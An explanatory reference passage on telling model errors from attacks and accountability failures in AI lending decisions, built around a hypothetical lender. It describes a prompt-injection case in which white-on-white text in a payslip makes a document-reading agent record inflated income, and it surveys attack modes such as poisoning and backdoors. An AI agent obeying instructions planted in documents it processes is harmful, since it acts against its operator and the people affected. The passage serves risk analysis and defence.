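# Model error, adversarial attack and organisational accountability in AI decisions

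## What error, attack and accountability mean

Organisations use AI systems to help decide who gets a loan, a job interview or a hospital bed, and some of those decisions are wrong. A system may fail because of its own limits, which is a model error, or because somebody deliberately made it fail, which is an attack. Accountability is the duty of the organisation that relied on the system, in either case, to explain the decision, let others judge it and bear the consequences. Risk managers and auditors often list all three as AI risks, although accountability is a duty rather than a cause of wrong decisions.

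### A lender and three complaints

A hypothetical lender receives 10,000 loan applications a month. A language-model agent reads the supporting documents (payslips, bank statements, identity papers), copies the figures into the application file and emails the applicant if a page is missing. A scoring model then uses those figures and the applicant's credit history to estimate how likely the applicant is to repay. The lender grants the loan if the score is above a cut-off and refuses it otherwise. A loan officer can overrule the result but looks at few of the files. The lender bought the scoring model from a software firm but built the agent itself, on a general-purpose language model that it rents from an AI company.

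Three complaints reach the manager in one month. A nurse with a steady salary and no debts asks why the lender turned her down. She would have repaid the loan, but her credit history is only eleven months long, and the scoring model learned from past borrowers among whom a short history often went with missed payments.

The lender's collections staff complain about a loan on which the borrower has never made a payment. His payslip file contained an instruction to record four times his real income, written in white text on a white background where no human reader would notice it. The agent recorded the inflated income, and the scoring model returned a high score.

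A shopkeeper also asks why the lender refused him. The refusal may have been correct, but nobody can explain it, because the lender stored his score without the figures used to calculate it, the software firm has since updated the model, and the loan officer on duty that day does not remember the file.

### The terms

A **model error** is a wrong output that arises from the system's own limits, with nobody trying to cause it. The nurse's refusal is one, because a short history is a bad sign for many applicants and the scoring model has too little information to pick out the exceptions. A system's limits also include the range of uses it suits. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly with two other US bank regulators, warns that even a sound model with accurate outputs can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. If the lender used a model built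 for car loans to assess mortgage applications, the resulting bad refusals would be model errors, even though the software worked as its developer intended.

An **attack** is a deliberate attempt to make an AI system act against the interests of those who run or rely on it. The borrower with the doctored payslip used prompt injection, which means placing text where a language model will read it and follow the attacker's instructions instead of its operator's. He used the same upload page as everyone else and did not break into anything, but his intention made it an attack. Engineers have long made the same distinction in other terms. According to *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), safety traditionally means protecting people from unintentional harm, while security means protection from intentional harm. A failed attempt is still an attack, and so is one aimed at a customer, as when someone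 tampers with a rival's records so that the lender will refuse the rival a loan.

**Accountability** is an organisation's duty to explain a decision, be judged on it and bear the consequences. This definition follows *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), in which the public administration scholar Mark Bovens defined accountability in European government as a relationship between an actor and a forum, the person or body to whom the actor must answer. The actor has to inform the forum about its conduct and justify it, the forum can ask questions and pass judgement, and the actor may face consequences. Bovens chose "consequences" over "sanctions" because many ombudsmen cannot punish anyone but can still obtain redress for people. He was writing about officials and public agencies, but the scheme also applies to a private lender, with a court, a bank supervisor or an ombudsman as the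 forum.

Bovens also held that transparency alone is not accountability, since openness need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. Even if the lender published a full description of its scoring model, the shopkeeper would still have no explanation of his own refusal. His complaint fails at the first stage of the accountability relationship because the lender has no explanation to give a forum.

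A **control** is a measure that prevents, detects or corrects a harm. Software that strips hidden text from uploaded files prevents harm, a monthly review of refusals among applicants with short histories helps to detect it, and a loan officer with the power to reverse a refusal can correct it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) uses the word more narrowly, to mean monitoring a system after its creation and intervening where needed. That definition would leave out any check the lender makes before it starts using a system.

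The **developer** is the organisation that builds an AI system, and the **deployer** is the one that uses it to make decisions. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, separates developers of general-purpose models from developers of specialised systems for one industry. The AI company is a general-purpose developer, and the software firm is a specialised one. The lender is the deployer of both its systems and also the developer of the agent, which it built. The EU's AI Act uses the similar terms "provider" and "deployer". Under the Act's definitions, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 3* page, a provider can also be an organisation that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name. The lender would therefore still be a provider if it had hired a contractor to build the agent.

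An **AI agent** is an AI system that takes actions through tools such as email, files or payment systems. The glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* adds that an agent makes plans, adapts over several steps and works with little or no human oversight. The lender's agent is a modest example, but it can write into application files and send messages, so a hidden instruction can change what the lender does. The scoring model is not an agent because it only returns a number.

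### Two causes and one duty

When the collections staff first opened the file on the unpaid loan, they thought the agent might have misread a blurred figure or somebody might have fooled it. Either would have left the same false income in the file. The hidden text showed that there had been an attack, but the attack was only part of the cause. The borrower's trick worked because the agent cannot reliably tell a document's contents from its operator's instructions, and because nothing in the process compared the stated income with the bank statements. A full account of the loan would include both the borrower's intention and the system's weakness.

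The lender must account for the loan whether the agent misread the figure or the borrower planted the text. What it must disclose and repair will differ between the two cases, and the consequences may differ too. The lender already owes the shopkeeper an answer to his complaint, even though nobody knows why he was refused or whether the refusal was wrong.

An investigator who asks whether a wrong decision came from error or attack is doing part of what the duty of accountability requires. *An Interactionist View of Accountability* quotes Olsen's 2015 statement that accountability "involves establishing facts and assigning causality and responsibility".

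*AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an extract from the AI risk framework of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), includes a diagram that reflects this difference. Reliability and security have their own boxes, and a vertical box marked "Accountable & Transparent" stands beside them because, according to the caption, it relates to all the other characteristics.

Other lists are flat. *The Eticas AI Risk Taxonomy* (Galdon Clavell, Accuosto and Gohar, 2026), an audit firm's catalogue, has ten top-level categories, including "Reliability", "Security and Misuse" and "Governance", which covers accountability. A table of agent risks in *The Perils of Agency* (2026) includes unauthorised use by attackers, errors in an agent's reasoning and the difficulty of assigning responsibility for its actions. *Risk Architecture for AI-Native Engineering Teams* (Iyer, 2026) sorts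 failures into six clusters, including security and "ownership/accountability".

Such lists mix what went wrong with who had to answer for it, which makes real cases hard to classify. Iyer's example of an ownership failure is *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, a 2024 ruling in which a Canadian tribunal held an airline liable for a refund policy that its chatbot had invented. Iyer concedes that the case also fits the cluster for autonomous behaviour, but files it under ownership because the dispute over responsibility is sharpest there. Any incident that ends before a tribunal will tend to involve both a failure and a dispute over who is responsible for it. A reader who counted incidents by cluster would miss the chatbot's failure in this case, because it is filed only under ownership.

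The usual definition of risk points the same way. In the AI Act, risk combines the probability of a harm with its severity, and in the Playbook that accompanies its framework NIST gives the rough formula

risk ≈ impact × likelihood.

The lender can estimate how likely its scoring model is to refuse a sound applicant. It can at least guess how likely someone is to plant text in a payslip, though that depends on what other people choose to do. A duty has no likelihood of its own, so an "accountability risk" in a list makes most sense as the risk that the lender will fail to meet its duty, as it did with the shopkeeper.

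There are good practical reasons for the flat lists. Galdon Clavell and colleagues criticise catalogues that put a biased dataset, a discriminatory outcome and a lack of diversity in the development team on the same level. Yet they base their own subcategories on what an auditor has to do, splitting a risk that would need two methods of assessment and merging risks that auditors would always test together. They also include governance because they see it as the main point of failure in real incidents, where systems discriminate because no process required anyone to check for fairness before launch. They draw this from audits of more than fifty systems but don't say how many incidents they counted, so it is best taken as the judgement of experienced practitioners.

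Their judgement raises an objection to separating causes cleanly from duties, because weak accountability can help to produce wrong decisions. If the lender had made somebody responsible for reviewing refusals of people with short histories, it might have caught the nurse's case, so the missing review counts among the causes as a missing control. The duty to explain is still separate, because the lender would owe the nurse the same explanation even with every review in place.

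### Why organisations keep them apart

A lender that confuses the causes fixes the wrong thing. If its staff mistook the payslip loan for a model error, they might retrain the scoring model on better data, and the next doctored file would still work. If they mistook the nurse's refusal for an attack, they could spend weeks looking for an intruder while the model kept refusing people like her. If they identified both causes correctly but did nothing more, the shopkeeper would still be waiting.

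The work also calls for different skills. Galdon Clavell and colleagues keep attacks and unintentional failures in separate categories because threat modelling and quality assurance are different disciplines. A threat model is a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do, and writing one takes a suspicious imagination that is of little use for measuring how often a scoring model is wrong. At the lender the division might look like this:

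| | Evidence | A control that fits | Who usually handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model error | A pattern across many applications, such as refusals of people who go on to repay other lenders | Validation, an assessment of whether the model works as intended and where its limits lie | Data scientists and model validators |
| Attack | Traces of intent, sometimes in a single file, such as white text in a payslip | Removing hidden text before the agent opens an upload | Security staff |
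| Accountability | A record of what went into a decision, what came out and who approved it | A complaints process with the power to reverse a refusal | Compliance officers, lawyers and a named executive |

In a small firm, one person may do all of this work, but the evidence still differs from row to row. A single file can be enough to prove an attack, while proving a model error usually takes more evidence than one refusal.

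The bottom row is the easiest to leave without an owner, especially when agents are involved. Iyer points out that an agent's harmful action may implicate the model, the person who wrote its instructions, the owner of the tool it used or the manager who approved it. For the payslip loan, the lender's staff could plausibly blame the AI company, the colleagues who configured the agent or the team that runs the upload page. Unless the lender has decided beforehand who answers for the agent's work, these groups may pass the complaint back and forth for some time.

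### Guidance and law

A risk framework is a set of categories and procedures that an organisation uses to find, rate and reduce what could go wrong. NIST suggests in its Playbook that organisations define who is responsible for monitoring an AI system, document its purpose and limits, prepare a plan for incidents and give affected people a way to contest an outcome. The NIST framework, which NIST is now revising, is voluntary and flexible, as the law firm Eversheds Sutherland explained to its clients in *New NIST AI framework offers guidance on risk management and governance*. The AI Act, by contrast, is law, and organisations within its scope have to comply.

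Guidance from a regulator can fall between the two. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies state that their 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They may still act if poor management of models leads to a violation of law or to unsafe practices. The guidance is meant chiefly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and it excludes generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing. If the lender were such a bank, the guidance would cover its scoring model but not the agent that accepted the doctored payslip. The bank would have to work out suitable controls for the agent under its own risk policies. One of the agencies, the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), announced in its bulletin *Model Risk Management* (2026) that the regulators plan to ask for information on how banks use generative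 and agentic AI. The bulletin also withdrew the OCC's 1997 guidance on credit scoring models.

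## How risk frameworks draw the distinctions

Risk frameworks differ on where to start when analysing an AI failure. Some start with whether anyone intended it. Others start with the property the system lost, such as reliability or secrecy, or with the source of the risk. The choice has practical effects, because lenders that use different schemes will file complaints under different headings and may call in different staff.

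### Sorting by intent

*Failure Modes in Machine Learning* (Siva Kumar, O'Brien and colleagues, 2019) divides failures by intent. The group, from Microsoft and Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, wanted engineers, lawyers and policymakers to share one vocabulary when other catalogues covered either attacks or accidents. In an intentional failure, an adversary tries to change the system's result, extract its private training data or steal the model. In an unintentional failure, there is no adversary, and the system produces an outcome that is "formally correct but completely unsafe".

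The group listed eleven intentional modes. The table gives an invented example of each at the lender, and the last column shows whether the group judged that the attacker breaks a technical rule about access.

| Intentional mode | What it might look like at the lender | Breaks access rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | An applicant alters a document until the system gives the answer he wants | No |
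| Poisoning | Someone slips false repayment records into the data for the next scoring model | No |
| Model inversion | Someone works out a borrower's private details from the model's answers | No |
| Membership inference | Someone finds out whether a particular person's record was in the training data | No |
| Model stealing | A rival submits many applications and builds a copy of the scoring model from the results | No |
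| Reprogramming | Someone gets the agent's language model to do unrelated work at the lender's expense | No |
| Physical adversarial example | An applicant prints a pattern on paper that misleads the software after scanning | No |
| Malicious provider recovering training data | The software firm queries a model trained on the lender's records and reconstructs them | Yes |
| Supply chain attack | Someone tampers with a model before the lender downloads it | Yes |
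| Backdoor | A supplier trains the scoring model to approve any application with a secret mark | Yes |
| Exploiting software dependencies | Someone uses a bug in the program that opens uploaded files | Yes |

In seven of the eleven modes, including model stealing, the attacker has no more access than an ordinary customer. In a model-stealing experiment that Siva Kumar and colleagues cite, researchers took less than ten minutes and 1,150 queries to copy a model that rated people as good or bad credit risks. The list has no entry for prompt injection, but the closest match for the borrower's doctored payslip is perturbation, in which the attacker quietly modifies what he submits.

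There are six unintentional modes:

- Reward hacking, in which a system trained by rewards earns them without doing what its designers wanted.
- Side effects, in which such a system damages its surroundings on the way to its goal, like a cleaning robot that knocks over a vase.
- Distribution shift, a difference between the cases a model learned from and the cases it now meets. In one simulation, software agents that had learned to avoid lava failed when researchers moved the lava slightly.
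- Natural adversarial examples, which are unaltered inputs that the system happens to get wrong.
- Common corruption, such as noise, tilt or fog in an image.
- Incomplete testing, in which nobody tried the system under the conditions it would meet in use.

Most of these categories come from research on game-playing agents and image recognition, and none closely fits the nurse's refusal. She is the same kind of borrower as earlier ones, so there was no shift, and her application was not blurred or unusual. Incomplete testing is the closest match, if the software firm never checked how its model treats people with short histories. The test of intent puts her case in the correct half of the taxonomy but does little to help an analyst explain what went wrong.

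The list has influenced security work most. Microsoft began to require a threat model from every engineer who builds a machine-learning system. The taxonomy provides the structure for Microsoft's *Threat Modeling AI/ML Systems and Dependencies*, which advises engineers to assume that an attacker has already compromised their training data and whoever supplied it.

The MIT AI Risk Repository is a database of more than 1,700 risks taken from 74 earlier frameworks. As Galdon Clavell and colleagues describe it, the repository classifies the cause of each risk by intent (intentional or unintentional), and also by entity (a human or an AI) and timing (before or after deployment). A second classification covers seven domains of harm. The payslip loan is easy to classify because a human caused it intentionally after deployment. The refusal of the nurse's application is an unintentional failure by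 an AI, but its timing is debatable because the model acquired the weakness in training and the harm occurred only when she applied.

Classifying the entity separately from the intent covers cases that the 2019 list leaves out. One is a loan officer who accepts a bad score without reading the file, and so causes harm unintentionally. Another would be an AI system that pursues a harmful end of its own, since Siva Kumar and colleagues limit the intentional half of their list to systems under attack by an adversary.

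Chin (2025), in *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks*, goes further and makes intent one of seven dimensions. The others include whether one agent or several caused the harm, whether it spread to third parties, and whether the model was competent. A model can be dangerous because it succeeds at something people do not want or because it fails at something they do want. Chin writes about catastrophes such as biological weapons and loss of control over AI, but competence also separates two of the lender's cases. The scoring model failed to recognise a reliable borrower. The agent followed written instructions well, and the borrower exploited this.

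### Sorting by the property lost

NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) lists seven characteristics of a trustworthy system rather than types of failure. The system should be "valid and reliable", safe, "secure and resilient", "accountable and transparent", and "explainable and interpretable". It should also protect privacy and be fair, which includes controlling harmful bias. An analyst who uses the framework to sort failures has to ask which characteristic was missing, regardless of whether anyone intended the failure.

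NIST's AI Risk Management Framework pairs "secure" with "resilient", which puts protection against attackers and the ability to withstand accidents under one heading. According to *Creating trustworthy AI and reducing liability with NIST's AI Risk Management Framework*, a summary by the law firm Metaverse Law, a secure system maintains its confidentiality, integrity and availability through mechanisms that prevent unauthorised access and use. A resilient system withstands unexpected adverse events or changes in its environment, which include attacks as well as recessions that change who applies for loans.

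NIST divides risk management into four functions: govern, map, measure and manage. Governing applies to all of an organisation's risk processes, while the other three can apply to a single system at a particular stage of its life. The lender might govern by deciding who approves new models, and measure by counting how often the scoring model refuses people who would have repaid.

Version 1.0 of NIST's AI Risk Management Framework is still the published version, but a revision is under way. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the White House told NIST to remove references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion. None of those subjects is related to the distinction between error, attack and accountability. However, the revision could change how NIST describes fairness, which matters to a lender whose errors harm some groups more than others.

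NIST has been adding profiles, which apply the framework to particular technologies or sectors. It published one for generative AI in 2024 and, according to its *AI Risk Management Framework* page, released a concept note for another on critical infrastructure in April 2026. For security, NIST also has a separate taxonomy of attacks, and it scheduled a workshop for January 2026 on the preliminary draft of a Cyber AI Profile. A security team could therefore work mainly from different NIST documents than model validators do, even though the main framework covers both jobs.

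Microsoft published another taxonomy in 2025, for AI agents, and this time sorted failures by their effects. A security failure compromises the system's confidentiality, integrity or availability. A safety failure affects the responsible use of AI and often harms users or society, as when an agent gives some users worse service than others without being told to. Microsoft's testers drew the categories from their attempts to break the company's agents, then refined them with colleagues and outside practitioners.

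A second axis separates novel failures from existing ones. Novel failures occur only in agents. Microsoft's example is a breakdown in communication between agents. Existing failures, such as bias or invented facts, also occur in other AI systems but matter more when an agent can act on them. The borrower's hidden instruction would probably count as an existing failure, since hidden text can also mislead a chatbot that has no tools. It did more damage at the lender because the agent could write to the application file.

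Microsoft's definition of a security failure covers more than attacks. If the lender's agent confused two email addresses and sent one applicant's bank statement to another, the loss of confidentiality would make this a security failure even without an attack. Siva Kumar and colleagues would have classed it as unintentional. An analyst who counts the "security" entries in an incident log therefore cannot assume that each one was an attack.

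Galdon Clavell and colleagues also sort by the kind of harm, and one of their worked examples shows how a tester can treat hostile effort as a matter of degree. They took published results on whether an early version of GPT-4 would reveal email addresses that a user had entered into its context. It revealed none when the tester just asked, 51% when the tester first showed it one example of a disclosure, and 84% after three examples. They count all three results as one privacy finding and grade it by the worst result, because an average would have hidden how quickly the protection failed. Whether a real leak of this kind was an attack would depend on who asked and why, which the finding does not record.

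### Sorting by the source of the risk

In 2025 Google DeepMind divided the risks of advanced AI into four areas, which Chin lists as misuse, misalignment, mistakes and structural risks. The first three differ in where the trouble begins. Misuse begins with a person who wants to do harm. Misalignment begins with an AI system whose goals conflict with what people want, which is similar to an agent exceeding its instructions without an attacker. Mistakes begin with a system that gets something wrong.

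Structural risks arise from the way many parts fit together. Chin links them to the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", in which components that each seem to work as intended together cause a disaster. For example, if most lenders in a country bought the same scoring model, people with short credit histories might be unable to borrow from anyone. No single lender would have decided to exclude them, and each could defend its own refusals.

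DeepMind's division splits the large group of unintended failures. Refusing the nurse is a mistake if one lender did it and part of a structural problem if they all did. The payslip loan is harder to place because it looks like misuse, but the borrower was not the agent's operator and never gave it an order in the usual way. The shopkeeper's complaint fits none of the four areas, because nobody knows yet whether anything went wrong with his score.

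China's national framework also sorts risks by source. According to Galdon Clavell and colleagues, it separates risks within the technology from those that arise in its application and those that follow from its wider use. Their own catalogue is organised by the kinds of harm an auditor tests for, and they found the two so different that they matched only the broad categories. They concluded that auditors, developers and policymakers each need their own arrangement. Chin is more critical of the literature on catastrophic risks, where the categories seemed "fairly subjective".

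### Six mechanisms drawn from incidents

Hoffmann (2025), a research fellow at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), tried to derive the categories in *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* from recorded harm. She used the AI Incident Database, a nonprofit collection of more than 1,200 incidents and near misses.

CSET had already annotated more than 200 incidents, tracing in each the "chain of harm", the series of events that led from the use of an AI system to the damage. An incident counted only if the system's behaviour was directly linked to the harm. Hoffmann identified six mechanisms from patterns that recurred in these chains. The incidents were not a random sample, however, and the database had grown by more than half since the work began in 2023, so she then sorted a random sample of 200 incidents to see whether the mechanisms still applied.

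Three of the mechanisms are intentional, and they differ in who means harm:

- Harm by design, in which the developer builds a system for a harmful purpose. Apps that turn photographs of women into fake nudes are a common example.
- AI misuse, in which a user turns a system to harm against its developer's wishes. In 2023 members of the forum 4chan used a commercial voice generator to put hateful words in the mouths of celebrities.
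- Attacks on AI systems, in which a cyberattack causes the harmful behaviour.

In the other three, nobody means harm:

- AI failure, which covers errors, malfunctions, declining performance and bias. The database has at least eleven incidents in which faulty facial recognition led to a wrongful arrest.
- Failure of human oversight. A testing company's software flagged 97% of the recordings from an English test as suspicious, and its staff still went on to classify more than half of those tests as invalid. The British government cancelled thousands of visas as a result.
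- Integration harm, in which a working system does damage because of the setting into which people put it. Chicago's gunfire detectors doubled the number of police dispatches of that kind, and officers then took longer to reach people who had called for help.

AI failure was the most common mechanism in the random sample, occurring in 89 of the 200 incidents. In another 48, Hoffmann could tell that somebody had intended harm but not whether they had misused an existing model or built one for the purpose. Most incidents involved unintentional mechanisms. The counts add up to more than 200 because one incident could have several mechanisms.

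The distribution supports the view that ordinary failure deserves at least as much attention as attack, but Hoffmann's caveats limit how strongly it does so. She regards intent as a spectrum, with many cases of negligence and some of reckless disregard for an obvious danger falling between deliberate and unforeseeable harm. When she could not tell where a case belonged, she treated the harm as unintentional unless there was evidence otherwise. That is a fair rule for an outsider who cannot read a company's emails, but it increases the number of cases counted as unintentional.

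The mechanisms also occur together. Hoffmann notes that people often attack an AI system to misuse it, and that a model and its human supervisor can perform badly at the same time. In the payslip loan, for example, the borrower planted the text, and no employee compared the false income with his bank statements.

The database also depends on press reports, so it overrepresents dramatic events and subjects already in the news. Most of the attacks it records took place in experiments and harmed nobody. A lender that received a few doctored payslips would have good reason not to disclose them, and one nurse's refusal would not make the news. The figure of 89 in 200 therefore describes only reported incidents, and the lender should not use it to estimate what share of its own bad decisions are errors.

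Some of the harms in Hoffmann's categories are neither model errors nor attacks. If the lender had ordered a scoring model that steered poorer applicants towards more expensive loans, the model would be working as its owner wished, and the result would be harm by design. Integration harm can also be neither, as when Starbucks used scheduling software that predicted customer numbers and cut costs as intended but left staff with unpredictable hours and incomes. In both cases an organisation would still bear some responsibility.

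### Where accountability sits

NIST lists "accountable and transparent" as a characteristic of a trustworthy system. The wording is slightly odd, because a scoring model cannot answer to a court or an ombudsman; the lender that uses it must. In practice, much of this duty falls under NIST's govern function, which deals with the organisation.

Galdon Clavell and colleagues treat accountability as an area of risk, one of three groups in their Governance category. It covers responsibilities, the right to take decisions, and redress. The other two groups are documentation, including the records an auditor would need, and compliance with laws and internal policy. An auditor here tests whether the lender is equipped to meet its duty, which is easier to examine than the duty itself.

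They connect this category most closely with ISO/IEC 42001:2023, the first international standard for managing AI within an organisation. It requires policies, defined roles and impact assessments, and a company can be certified as complying with it. Their July 2026 paper still uses the 2023 edition. They point out that the standard governs management processes, not the measured behaviour of a system. The lender could hold a valid certificate and keep refusing applicants like the nurse.

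Hoffmann treats accountability as a remedy. None of her six mechanisms is named after it, but she recommends clearly assigned responsibilities and complaints procedures in which a human reviews the decision. In one of her cases, Arkansas used an algorithm to set the hours of home care for people with disabilities, and it miscalculated them for more than 19% of recipients. Many complained, but neither the state agency nor the software supplier found the fault until a lawsuit forced them to look. A working complaints process might have found the error much sooner, and so reduced the harm as well as explained it.

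Chin also lists better accountability among the measures for reducing risk, but only for unintentional risks. The measures for intentional risks include customer identity checks and stronger security. An organisation has no less to explain after an attack, the payslip loan suggests, since somebody at the lender decided that the agent's figures didn't need checking. A reader could take Chin's lists to mean that it has less to explain.

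Risks can also be sorted by accountability. Chin mentions a taxonomy with six types of risk, including "diffusion of responsibility", where no particular person is answerable, "willful indifference", and weaponisation by criminals or states. Wilful indifference describes much of the middle of Hoffmann's spectrum. If the software firm knew that its model refused sound applicants with short histories and sold it anyway, "model error" would be accurate but would leave out the firm's knowledge, which mattered most to the nurse.

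### The three complaints under four frameworks

The table puts the lender's complaints where each framework seems to lead.

| Complaint | Siva Kumar and colleagues | NIST | Galdon Clavell and colleagues | Hoffmann |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The nurse's refusal | Unintentional, with no close match | Valid and reliable | Reliability | AI failure, perhaps with a failure of human oversight |
| The payslip loan | Intentional, closest to perturbation | Secure and resilient | Security and Misuse | Attack or misuse |
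| The shopkeeper's unexplained refusal | No place | Accountable and transparent; explainable and interpretable | Governance | No mechanism yet; a complaints process is the remedy |

None of the four frameworks treats the refusal of the nurse's loan as an attack, but they differ in how they treat the people around the model. Hoffmann's scheme draws attention to the loan officer, who had the power to overrule the score and probably never opened the file. NIST and Galdon Clavell and colleagues would also class the case under fairness if short credit histories were concentrated in a protected group, such as recent immigrants of one ethnic origin. Hoffmann would not have to reclassify it, since her definition of AI failure already includes bias.

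The payslip loan is an attack under the definition this reference uses, but Hoffmann's examples could support classifying it as either an attack or misuse. She classifies prompt injection as an attack, but classifies as misuse a case in which antisemitic groups labelled pictures of portable ovens "Jewish baby stroller" so that Google's image search returned them for that phrase. Much like the borrower, those groups put text where they knew software would read it, and the software behaved as designed. Hoffmann distinguishes subverting a system from exploiting its normal working, which is very hard to do with a language model because its normal working is to follow text.

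Definitions of "integrity" also differ. Siva Kumar and colleagues define it as an assurance that only authorised parties can modify the system, and they class perturbation as a breach of it. The borrower modified only his own payslip, so his case better fits Hoffmann's description of an integrity attack as one that aims to compromise a model's performance.

The frameworks differ most on the shopkeeper's case. Siva Kumar and colleagues require a failure that can be classified, and Hoffmann requires a harm directly linked to the system's behaviour. Nobody can show either, because the lender did not keep the figures behind his score. NIST and Galdon Clavell and colleagues can classify the complaint at once, because they count a missing record as a defect whether or not the refusal was right. If the lender based its incident log on the 2019 list alone, his complaint would not appear there, and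 staff who relied on the log would not know that he was still waiting for an answer.

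## Model errors and the controls that reduce them

A model that predicts who will repay a loan will be wrong about some applicants, however carefully its developer builds it. The lender can still reduce the errors, or accept more of one kind in exchange for fewer of another. To do either sensibly, the lender has to know how often the model is wrong, and it usually doesn't know this for people like the nurse.

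### Where errors come from

The decision to refuse the nurse a loan began with unrepresentative data. Suppose only one in fifty of the software firm's past borrowers had less than a year of credit history, and most of those were students with irregular incomes. The model could learn little about nurses from them, and more records of the same kind would hardly help. The firm would need to find more borrowers like her, or give the model another fact that distinguishes her from the students, such as time in the current job.

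A model can also learn the wrong thing from good data. The lender wants to know who will repay over five years, but if the firm waited five years for every result, the model it sold would be out of date. The firm may instead train the model to predict who falls 90 days behind in the first year. That outcome is a proxy, a measurable substitute for the one that matters. A borrower who misses three payments during an illness and then repays in full counts as a failure, while one who pays for a year and then stops counts as a success. A test that uses the same proxy will miss this problem, so the firm should also check the model against older loans that have run their full term.

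Distribution shift, a change in the data a model receives, can make a model less accurate than it was at launch. For example, steady workers may lose their jobs in a recession, or a lender may start advertising to self-employed people whose incomes vary from month to month. The lender's scoring model still applies the patterns it learned from earlier borrowers.

Language models add an error that the scoring model cannot make. They generate likely text, so where information is missing they may produce a plausible falsehood, called a hallucination. If a scanner cuts off the edge of a payslip, the lender's agent may enter a monthly income of $3,400 because that figure fits the rest of the page. The scoring model then uses the figure as if the applicant had supplied it. The agent could also email an applicant about a missing page and mention a fee that doesn't exist. In its November 2026 framework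 for bank examiners, the OCC singled out hallucinations about fees, rates, account status and policies, according to Legal 500's *Hallucinated Fees And Rates As A Compliance Risk* (2026). The safeguards it suggests include limiting what a system may tell customers on its own and verifying its statements where the stakes are higher.

A published error rate for a language model is a poor guide to how often this happens at the lender, because the rate depends on the documents, the instructions and the version of the model. The lender has to check its own files. If staff compared 400 application files with the original documents and found six wrong incomes, the estimated error rate would be 1.5%, or 150 files a month. Because the sample is small, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 320. Even a sample of 300 files with no mistakes would be consistent with an error rate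 of 1%. The lender would also have to repeat the check whenever the AI company updated the model.

The last source of error is using a sound model for a purpose it doesn't suit. The lender might start using its repayment scores to set interest rates as well as to approve loans. Approving loans mainly requires the model to rank applicants correctly, but setting rates also requires accurate probabilities. If the model estimates a 10% risk of default for a group whose real risk is 15%, the ranking may still be correct, but the lender will charge that group too little to cover its losses. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies advise banks to analyse a new use and its limitations, and to review whether existing controls are enough, before extending a model to that use.

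### What the overall error rate hides

Suppose that 8,000 of the lender's 10,000 monthly applicants would repay a loan and 2,000 would default. The scoring model sorts them as follows.

| | Approved | Refused | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Would repay | 7,200 | 800 | 8,000 |
| Would default | 600 | 1,400 | 2,000 |
| Total | 7,800 | 2,200 | 10,000 |

The model is wrong about 600 people who default and 800 who would have repaid, so its overall error rate is 1,400 ÷ 10,000, or 14%. A lender that approved everybody would be wrong 20% of the time, so the model improves on that by only 6 percentage points.

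The error rate is higher among refused applicants, where 800 of the 2,200 refusals (36%) are wrong. The model refuses only a tenth of the applicants who would repay, but they outnumber future defaulters four to one, so that tenth makes up a large share of the refusals. A manager who reported "86% accuracy" to the board would be telling the truth but omitting the share of refusals that are wrong, which is the figure that matters most to the nurse.

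Errors can also affect some groups more than others. If 500 of the 8,000 good applicants had short credit histories and the model refused 200 of them, their rate of wrongful refusal would be 40%, against 8% for everyone else. The combined rate would still be 10%, which would hide the difference. Hoffmann recounts a well-known example, the news organisation ProPublica's 2016 analysis of COMPAS, software that US courts used to predict whether defendants would reoffend. The analysis covered more than 18,000 people. The software wrongly labelled black defendants high-risk almost twice as often as white defendants, and white defendants were twice as likely to be wrongly labelled low-risk.

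### Moving the cut-off

The lender can change the balance of errors without altering the model, by raising or lowering the score an applicant needs. The table compares the current cut-off with two alternatives. Its last column assumes that each default costs the lender $3,000 and each good borrower it turns away costs $1,000 in lost profit.

| Cut-off | Defaulters refused | Good applicants refused | Overall error | Refusals that are wrong | Monthly cost |
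|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 1,000 | 400 | 14% | 29% | $3.4 million |
| Current | 1,400 | 800 | 14% | 36% | $2.6 million |
| Strict | 1,700 | 1,800 | 21% | 51% | $2.7 million |

The lenient and current cut-offs have the same overall error rate, yet the lenient one costs $800,000 a month more because more of its errors are defaults. The general formula is

expected cost per applicant = L × P(approved and would default) + G × P(refused and would repay),

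where L is the loss on a default, G is the profit lost on a good applicant, and P is the probability of each combination. At the current cut-off this gives $3,000 × 0.06 + $1,000 × 0.08 = $260 per applicant, or $2.6 million for 10,000 of them.

For a single application, the lender does better to refuse when the expected loss from approving is greater than the expected profit. If p is the applicant's probability of default, that happens when p × L > (1 − p) × G, which rearranges to

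p > G ÷ (G + L).

With these costs, the lender should refuse anyone whose risk of default is above 25%. If a default cost $5,000 instead, the limit would fall to about 17%. The strict cut-off would then be the cheapest of the three, at $3.3 million a month, even though it makes the most errors. The rule depends on p being accurate. If the model's probabilities are too low, the lender will approve people it should refuse.

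The formula's result also depends on whose costs are included. The nurse may pay more interest elsewhere or go without the loan, and neither outcome appears in the lender's accounts. If each wrongful refusal also cost the applicant $2,500, and the lender counted that cost, the lenient cut-off would become the cheapest. Borrowers who default can also suffer, through debt collection and damaged credit, and counting their losses would push the cut-off back up. Someone at the lender has to decide which costs to count.

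Changing the cut-off reduces one kind of error but increases the other. To reduce both, the lender needs a model that separates good applicants from bad ones more accurately, which usually requires better data.

### The 800 borrowers the lender never sees

The calculations so far assume that somebody knows which applicants would have repaid, but the lender can only observe this for the people it approved. Of its 7,800 borrowers, 600 defaulted, a rate of 7.7%. The 2,200 people it refused have no loan to repay, so the lender cannot work out from its own records that 800 of them would have repaid, and it cannot calculate the 14% or the 36% either.

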